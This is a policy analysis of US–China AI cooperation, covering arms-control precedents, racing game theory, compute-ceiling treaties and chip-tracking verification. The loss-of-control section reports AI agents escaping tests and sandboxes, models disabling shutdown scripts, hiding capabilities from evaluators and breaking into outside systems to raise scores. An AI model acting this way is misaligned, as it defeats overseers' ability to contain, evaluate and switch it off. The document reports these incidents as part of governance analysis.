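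The Group did not fade away, despite the hope expressed in the 1993 editorial. The editorial also warned that even compliant states would see the Group as discriminatory, because its 25 members included no African country and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. The Australia Group (1994) reaffirmed the assurance but kept its licences, arguing that they were consistent with Article XI because they blocked only help for weapons programmes. The Group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, and its *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* still presents the controls as a way of carrying out the treaty.

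The two sides still disagree. Shaw (2023), speaking for Australia, told the treaty's members that export controls "do not inhibit legitimate trade". In November 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement (2025), a group of mostly developing countries, joined China in calling for the "removal of any discriminatory restrictions" on the transfer of peaceful chemical technology. They said such restrictions damaged trust between members and the treaty's long-term viability.

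The dispute over trade did not prevent the treaty's members from destroying all the chemical weapons stocks they declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

### Why some weapons can be negotiated separately

Zanders and French offer functional equivalence as another explanation for why states can sometimes deal with one kind of weapon separately from their wider rivalry. Two rivals have functional equivalence when a weapon plays the same part in both their military plans, so that a change by one leads to a similar change by the other. If both give up the weapon, neither loses anything it needed for some other purpose.

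US chemical weapons did not meet this condition at first. In the late 1940s the United States moved towards nerve agents mainly because the first Soviet atomic test had ended its nuclear monopoly, and it needed something to offset the larger Soviet army. If both countries had given up their chemical weapons, the Soviet army would still have had that advantage. By the 1970s and 1980s the United States had other weapons to offset it and kept chemical ones chiefly to deter Soviet chemical attacks. The two countries could then bargain over them, and President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 80% of the US stock if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level.

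Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Arab states have seen chemical weapons as an answer to Israel's nuclear ones. This shows that two issues can be hard to separate even when they involve entirely different technologies.

Biological weapons were easier to separate, but the result was worse. According to McCormack, Britain proposed in the late 1960s that negotiators deal with them separately from chemical weapons. A biological treaty was ready in less than three years, while the chemical one took two more decades. But Zanders and French attribute this speed partly to a consensus that biological weapons had little military use. The treaty has no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme despite signing it.

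By this measure, AI as a whole is a poor candidate for a separate agreement. The United States and China use it for cyber operations, intelligence, weapons, science and economic growth, and they depend on it in different ways. A single decision, such as whether a machine may launch a nuclear weapon, is a much better candidate. Both governments want a human to make that decision, and neither loses much if the other insists on the same. McGuire calls this case "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in its forces. The agreement of November 2026 on human involvement in major military operations suggests that the class may be slightly larger, though the commitment is vague enough to leave plenty of room for AI.

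### How the cases compare

The last two rows of the table show how differently two AI measures compare with the earlier cases.

| Case | What the agreement covers | What states compete over or withhold | Overlap | Main target of denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Greenhouse gas emissions | Solar panels, batteries and electric cars | Low | China, through US tariffs | Talks continued despite the trade war but stopped for three months over Taiwan |
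| Test bans, 1963 and 1996 | Test explosions | Warheads and their designs | Partial | The rival superpower, through secrecy | The superpowers stopped testing in the open air, but the 1996 treaty is not in force |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium, plants and atomic knowledge | The same | Almost complete | The Soviet Union | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material and equipment in countries without the bomb | Enrichment and other fuel technology | High | Countries that might build a first bomb | A lasting treaty with a lasting dispute over Article IV |
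| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Many of the same ingredients | High | States that might make chemical weapons | Destruction of all declared stocks, with a lasting dispute over Article XI |
| AI: a ceiling on training compute | Chips and training runs | The same | Almost complete | China | No agreement |
| AI: alerts about incidents | Reports of serious accidents | Chips, models and know-how | Low | China | Agreed in September 2026 |

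The nuclear and chemical treaties also regulate contested technology, and they have lasted, so AI agreements would not be unique in this respect. Which countries are denied the technology seems to matter at least as much as whether an agreement covers contested technology. In both treaty systems, the leading powers were mostly withholding technology from third countries, whereas in 1946 the United States was withholding it from the Soviet Union, the only country whose consent it really needed.

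Denying technology to the main rival was common in the Cold War. From about 1949 until 1994, Western governments coordinated their controls on exports of computers, machine tools and other advanced goods to the Soviet bloc, and this didn't stop the superpowers from limiting their missiles. But the missile treaties did not limit computers. A ceiling on AI compute would limit the same technology that the United States is denying to China, as the Baruch Plan would have done with nuclear technology and the Soviet Union.

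### What is distinctive about AI

AI differs from the earlier cases mostly in degree. One difference is how many uses it has. Chemistry is a general technology too, but negotiators could list the chemicals that worried them most and leave most of the industry alone. The same frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in computer networks, so limiting its training affects all of these uses.

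The line between civil and military versions is also less clear for AI. The figures for uranium show that the line was never as clear as people sometimes suppose, but uranium enriched to 90% has very few civilian uses. With chemicals, inspectors can compare the quantity in a plant with what its products require. By contrast, an army and a bank could be running identical copies of the same AI model.

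Private companies also play a larger part in AI. In 1946 the US government controlled the atomic plants and most of the people who knew how they worked. The chemical industry was private, so governments had to win it over. Australia brought together officials and companies from 66 countries in Canberra in 1989, and two years later hosted a trial inspection of a chemical plant in Melbourne. Chemical companies could support a ban on chemical weapons because they earned their money from dyes, plastics and medicines. Frontier models are the leading AI companies' main product, so a limit on training would directly affect their business.

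AI is also changing much faster. Governments negotiated the chemical treaty under a formal mandate for nine years, and its members first amended the list of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. McGuire estimates that AI models' capabilities double every four months. At that pace they would double 27 times in nine years, and any technical threshold set at the start of negotiations would be obsolete by the end. This is less of a problem for notification, because two governments can agree to report serious accidents without first defining what counts as a dangerous model.

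The most important difference is that in AI, China is both the main target of technology controls and the main partner for safety cooperation. The Australia Group has worked with non-members, and in 2018 it renewed a commitment to cooperate with them, including China. Its members could offer the assurance they gave in 1992 because their complaint was about weapons. Kenya, which linked the chemical treaty strongly to its own development, could build a large chemical industry without threatening any of them. The United States restricts chips partly because it fears misuse, but also because it wants to stay ahead. Even if inspections showed that China's AI systems were perfectly safe, Washington would still have the second reason to keep the controls.

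## Loss of control: a shared interest that calls for restraint

If any AI risk can be separated from the US–China rivalry, it should be loss of control, because neither government could benefit from it. A better weapon helps the country that builds it and threatens its rival, but an AI system that nobody can correct or stop would threaten both. Beijing has no reason to hope that an American model escapes, because the model could spread to Chinese computers.

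Small losses of control have already occurred with both countries' models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. A month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### How seriously each side takes it

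Chinese regulators have written about loss of control since September 2024, when they published the country's first AI safety framework. AsiaOne reports that the framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treated that edition as a guide to the thinking of China's technical experts and policy advisers, and found growing concern about loss of control.

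The third edition of China's AI safety framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, others hid their capabilities from evaluators, and some broke out of a test and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260, the standards committee that drafted the framework, also sees signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and urges vigilance about whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

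But TC260 also calls innovation and development the first priority. In its principle on loss of control, it asks for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but does not mention limits on training. The rivalry over chips appears even in China's main document on AI safety, where TC260 lists export controls by "certain countries" as a safety risk because they could cut off the supply of chips and software.

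China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control, but it is less clear how much danger Chinese officials see. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that they largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned about advanced US models, but as a threat to China's critical infrastructure rather than as systems that might escape human control.

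Scientists from both sides have been blunter. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Their co-authors included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

In the United States, the warnings come mostly from the companies that build the models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The US government has moved partly in the same direction. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

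### Two games with the same danger

A shared fear of losing control does not ensure that either side will hold back. Suppose each government chooses between holding back and racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each gets 6. If either races, there is a probability *r* that people lose control, which leaves both with 0. If the race goes well, a state that raced alone gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race and it goes well, each has an even chance of coming first, so each gets 6 on average. (These numbers are invented too.)

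If both governments believe that *r* is 50%, the payoffs are as follows, with the US payoff first in each cell:

| *r* = 50% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a hare. Here, each state prefers to hold back if the other does (a payoff of 6 against 5) and to race if the other races (3 against 1).

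If both believe that *r* is only 20%, the same choices become a prisoner's dilemma:

| *r* = 20% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 1.6 | 4.8, 4.8 |

Each state now does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Trust no longer helps, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, to receive a payoff of 8 instead of 6.

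The game changes at the level of risk, *r*, where racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint. This happens when 10 × (1 − *r*) = 6, so the threshold is 40%. A government that expects more from winning will hold back only if it sees a greater risk. If winning alone is worth 14 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 57%, and the race with a 50% risk becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

A government's view of how bad a catastrophe would be matters just as much. In these tables, losing the race (2) is not much better than a catastrophe (0). A government that considers human extinction far worse than coming second might value the three outcomes without a catastrophe at 102, 106 and 110 instead of 2, 6 and 10. Mutual restraint then beats racing alone whenever *r* is above 3.6%. So two governments can agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about whether racing alone is better than mutual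 restraint.

Rivalry has the opposite effect. If each government subtracts a share *w* of the other's payoff from its own, as in the earlier examples, the stag hunt at 50% becomes a prisoner's dilemma once *w* exceeds 0.2.

A government may also think its own system would be safer than its rival's. If Washington puts the risk at 20% when only the United States races and at 50% when only China does, it will want to race even if China holds back. Beijing can reason the same way, and then both race while each considers the other reckless. Roger Dearnaley applied this logic to companies in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, it will expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

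Even in a stag hunt, each state needs to be fairly sure that the other will hold back. Suppose Washington puts the probability that China will hold back at *c*. With *r* at 50%, holding back is worth 6*c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) and racing is worth 5*c* + 3 × (1 − *c*), so holding back is better only if *c* is above two-thirds. If *r* were 42%, Washington would have to be 92% sure, and if *r* were 80%, only 17% sure. Verification can provide some of this assurance, and it matters most when the perceived risk is only just high enough to create a stag hunt.

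In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if it lets one side respond in time when the other cheats, as in the repeated safety deal described earlier. But a race to superintelligence may have no later rounds, because the winner might gain a decisive advantage or everyone might lose control of the AI.

It is hard to tell whether the two governments think they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their request is what people in a stag hunt would ask for, but people in a prisoner's dilemma would feel the same pressure. Trump's view that winning would itself help to deal with the risks suggests a prisoner's dilemma, as does the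 view among Chinese officials that AI is governable.

### Who loses from each kind of restraint

In the tables, the two countries are equals and restraint is a single choice. In practice, the United States is ahead, and any agreement has to specify what each side must stop doing. Those limits affect the leader and the follower differently.

Suppose the amount of compute in each country's largest training run doubles every six months, and the leader's runs are four times as large as the follower's. The follower is then 12 months behind. Under a freeze, neither country may exceed its present level, so the leader's runs stay four times as large. Under a fixed ceiling at twice the leader's present level, the leader reaches the ceiling after six months and the follower after 18, and their runs are then the same size.

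The follower therefore has more reason to object to a freeze, and the leader has more reason to object to a ceiling. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports one analyst's view of China's position in September 2026, after Amodei proposed pacing AI development worldwide. The analyst, from the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

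A country that is behind and expects to fall further behind might still prefer a freeze to an open race. China could come to prefer one if US companies pull away by using AI to do AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

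A limit on AI-run research would fall mainly on whoever benefits most from that research, at present probably the leading US companies. It would address loss of control more directly than a limit on chips, because people could lose track of what is happening if each generation of AI builds the next. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), timed for the UN General Assembly that September, experts on AI governance urged countries to limit this process, known as recursive self-improvement.

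Such a limit needs a line between ordinary software tools and AI that builds its own successor. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines where that line might lie. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make chips run more efficiently. His proposal avoids sorting these uses by setting a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to develop future ones.

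The delay from a waiting period would be modest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the same model, built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

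Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If only US companies adopted the 60-day wait and Chinese development continued unchanged, the four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that lead. If both countries adopted it, the lead would shrink by less, though the country doing more AI-run research would still lose more time.

| Design | What happens to the lead | Who loses most |
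|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | It stays as it is | The follower, unless it expected to fall further behind |
| Fixed ceiling above the frontier | It disappears in the size of training runs, but may persist in know-how and in the number of chips available to run models | The leader |
| Limit on AI-run research in both countries | It grows more slowly or shrinks | Whoever benefits most from AI researchers |
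| The same limit in the United States alone | It shrinks by several months | The United States |

Negotiators can also combine these designs so that neither country bears the whole burden. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 combines slower research with more transparency and would spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would compensate those that are behind, but the leaders would have to give up their lead as well as slow down.

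### A treaty with a compute ceiling

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country, and would initially be the only members of its executive council. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The drafters suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, had years of proven success.

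The treaty would sort training runs by the number of operations they use:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** banned.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed only with the coalition's approval and under its monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** free of any approval or monitoring.

Training the model in the earlier example would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 120 times the upper limit. The ban would even cover new training runs the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running their existing models.

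Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speeds assumed earlier, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations but five years to reach 10²⁴. So a small secret group could break the approval rule fairly quickly, but would struggle to train a model large enough to be banned. Washington's rule on rented compute applies to data centres with about 760 comparable chips, a threshold nearly 50 times higher.

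The drafters estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, which would undermine such a limit. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as the illustrative frontier model after a little over four years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find violations.

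The drafters list giving up the US lead among the treaty's drawbacks. At first, though, the treaty would come closer to freezing that lead. US companies could keep using models trained far above the limit, while Chinese companies could not legally train new ones to match them. The United States would mainly lose the chance to use its lead to build superintelligence, and China would have to accept weaker models for as long as the halt lasted. Each government could plausibly conclude that the other had got the better deal.

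The treaty would keep export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but direct them mainly at countries outside the coalition. If a country pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other action to disrupt its work. If China joined, the controls would target third parties, as the lasting nuclear and chemical agreements mostly do. But Washington would have to either give up its main tool for staying ahead of China or persuade Beijing to join while still using it.

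The drafters acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to create it, since no government would accept such a risk from nuclear power. In the two games, their argument holds for a government that considers extinction far worse than losing the race. But with the payoffs in the first two tables, each state is still better off racing at a 10% risk.

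### Anthropic slows down alone

Without an agreement, a country or company can only slow itself down. The treaty's drafters estimate that a US pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Those months could still help if researchers spent them well, but the drafters think decades may be necessary.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a much smaller step, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

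Lifland reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six-week delay, so much of the progress that goes into a new model does not stop. On this estimate, Anthropic gave up less than 2% of even a six-month lead over China.

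Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short routine wait can matter more than a longer one-off delay because it slows every generation of models.

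Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by its delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one batch of models and would have spent the next weeks on later phases of training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had announced the delay so publicly that an employee would probably expose a fake one. Beijing would have the same doubts about a US pause, and it would have less reason to trust employees to speak up.

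The larger disagreement is about whether one-sided restraint should lead to a pause. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

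The two positions rest on different estimates of the danger and of how long it will last. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, a modest slowdown at home may be enough, and the rivalry is a smaller obstacle to safety. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, which the US lead cannot provide, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

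### Work that needs no restraint

Some work on loss of control, such as agreeing on what the term means, does not require anyone to slow down. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) proposes one in Chinese and English. It distinguishes between a system departing from its rules or from people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage the system. The distinction matters for an incident channel, because a model that misbehaves but responds to a shutdown command calls for a different alert from one that does not respond.

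Preparing for emergencies is another example. In July 2026, more than 20 experts and policymakers met in Shanghai to discuss monitoring frontier risks and responding to agents that escape control, according to Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). Two months earlier, Chinese regulators had told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. A US company could adopt similar measures without giving up any compute. The two governments could also agree in advance on whom to call if an agent from one country began copying itself onto servers in the other, since only the local authorities could order those servers switched off.

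The response to the Hugging Face intrusion shows that such help can pass between the US and China without a treaty. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, after more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful for the work, AsiaOne reported. But emergency measures help only while people can still find a system and switch it off. Preventing anyone from building a system that could hide from its monitors or outwit the people trying to stop it requires restraint.

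## Checking an agreement with the chips that are under embargo

Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that the other was complying, and chips are the easiest thing to check. People can copy a model's weights in minutes and carry know-how across borders, but chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and frontier training takes tens of thousands of them, which are hard to hide. Few companies can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns.

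The lower the limit on training, the more thorough the checks must be. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 chips would need about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 100,000 chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If inspectors lost track of just 1% of that number, the 4,500 missing chips could supply four secret clusters that each break the 10²⁴ limit in about a month, but would be less than a twentieth of the number needed to reach 10²⁶ in that time.

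### Counting chips and locating them

A registry records each chip's owner and location, much as governments register cars, so it shows how many chips should be in each country. It misses chips made before it began and chips from factories that do not report to it, and it has the wrong location for chips that owners move without telling anyone. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, therefore recommended combining a central registry with checks on where the chips are.

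The check it favoured uses signal delay to limit where a chip could be. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange, called a ping. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 km away. If a chip that should be near a server in Singapore were in Shanghai, 3,800 km away, the round trip alone would take 38 milliseconds. An operator can add delay but cannot remove it, so a ping can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away.

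According to IAPS, locating a chip by its response delay is harder to fake than GPS but much less precise. Precision matters near borders. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Shenzhen is just across the border, so the delay measured from a server in Hong Kong could hardly show whether a chip had crossed it.

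Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of whom Tavenner interviewed, compared five kinds of location check. They found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Inspections by post or video and inventory management software were not secure enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still thought pings had serious limitations and wanted physical inspections to supplement them.

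A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Pings also rely on the chip's maker to write the software and protect the key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer pings from the right place while the chip ran elsewhere.

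### Checking what the chips are doing

Records of training runs would show more directly whether a developer had kept to a treaty's limits. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would also keep a full record of the run, including its data and code. An inspector could pick a stretch of that record at random, repeat the calculation on a trusted computer and check whether the result matched the fingerprint.

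This recording could show how much compute went into a model if the developer declared every chip. But an inspector would need access to training data and methods, the know-how that companies most want to protect. The method also depends on the chip's maker even more than pings do, because the owner must not be able to switch the recording off. It is still at the research stage.

Inspecting data centres requires less new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with missiles. From 1988 to 2009, US inspectors watched the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to see what came out. Chips are much easier to carry past a guard than missiles, so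 inspectors would also point their own cameras at the chips to check that nobody removed, added or altered any.

Cameras and gate checks work the same way whoever made the chips, but they cannot show what the chips are computing and are useless at undeclared sites.

Satellites and electricity records can help find such sites. With cooling and other equipment, a chip of this class needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the 50,000 chips in the earlier training example would draw about 70 megawatts. The cooling equipment and power connections for that load are hard to hide from above. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and could look like part of a factory. These methods therefore work much better for checking a ceiling near today's frontier than one far below it.

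At a known site, power draw gives some idea of how hard the chips are working. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such estimates become difficult when a data centre mixes older chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds.

### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these methods to enforce the embargo. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting US chips to China. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves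 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

The details may still change. In its June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for every exported chip designed for AI data centres. The mechanism could be regular on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or pings. The department could also record each chip's location and current user.

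That record would be a chip registry. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) regrets that the registry is optional, because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

The bill still falls well short of what a treaty would need. Huizenga's version exempts chips inside the United States, where much of the world's frontier training happens. It would also cover few of the chips in China, because smuggled chips are unlikely to be reported and older ones were sold before the rules existed. It could, however, provide experience with running such checks on a large scale.

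Until recently, people disagreed about whether companies could do this at all. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of signal-delay checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Faisal reported that Nvidia went further at the end of November and said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

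Security is a more lasting objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location check would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding location is a small change. A small change can still create a weakness, particularly if the chip's owner is not allowed to inspect or disable the location check.

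### China's summons of Nvidia in July 2025

Beijing raised a version of this objection before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export controls. Washington had blocked sales in April and had only just agreed to allow them again. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

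Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a hidden way to access or control them. It then argued in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." that such features would help hackers and damage trust in US technology.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and it may have wanted a reason to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But the US proposals were real. Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling* had reported that Foster was planning a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Huizenga's version is milder because it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any other feature that would limit what a chip can do. A later Congress could still add such a requirement, and Chinese buyers would face that possibility for as long as they used the chips.

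A ping does not give the server control over the chip, but both features require the chip to run software controlled by someone other than the chip's owner. An inspector wants this because an owner who could change the software could make it send false reports. China might accept such software under a treaty that gave it the same access to US chips, but it has little reason to accept it from the country that is enforcing an embargo against it. When congressional leaders moved to add the three bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

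### What happens when China uses its own chips

US-built checks work only on US-designed chips, and the embargo gives China a reason to stop using those chips. The embargo is meant to keep China behind, but it also reduces how much of China's AI development the United States could verify. MacCarthy's *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) says that Chinese authorities regard US chips as a weakness Washington could exploit at any time. They would rather accept worse chips from Huawei for a while than depend on the United States permanently.

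Selling China more chips may not solve the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology found that allowing sales of the H200 did not appear to change China's drive to build its own chips. Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports in late 2026, although several large internet companies had reportedly obtained about 10,000 H200s each. The embargo has probably sped up China's move to its own chips, but Beijing would want to make it even without the embargo.

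Huizenga's version of the bill includes provisions in case tracked chips lose customers to untracked ones. The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if enough foreign chips without the tracking mechanisms were on the market and the rules placed an undue burden on US companies. It could also recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms, which would give foreign buyers a reason to accept them.

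The loss for a treaty is smaller than it appears. A scheme that ran on US software would have let Washington check on Beijing but not the reverse, so China was unlikely to agree even when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market.

The two countries do lose a reliable starting count of chips. When nearly all advanced chips came from TSMC, its production records could show roughly how many existed. Huawei's AI chips come mainly from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose output outsiders can only estimate. Anyone starting a registry in 2030 would have to trust China's figures for several years of production, or reconstruct them from factory records and equipment purchases. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with a country that made plutonium before inspections began.

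### Checks that both sides could trust

One way around the problem is to put the checking equipment outside the chip and let both countries help design it. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, offers a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the sensors had to meet a common standard. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. For data centres, the two sides could build several copies of a monitoring device and let each take some apart at random before installing the rest. Bucknall and colleagues warn that jointly built infrastructure can still contain backdoors. Random dismantling would make planting a backdoor riskier, but it could not rule out a flaw that neither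 side's engineers recognised.

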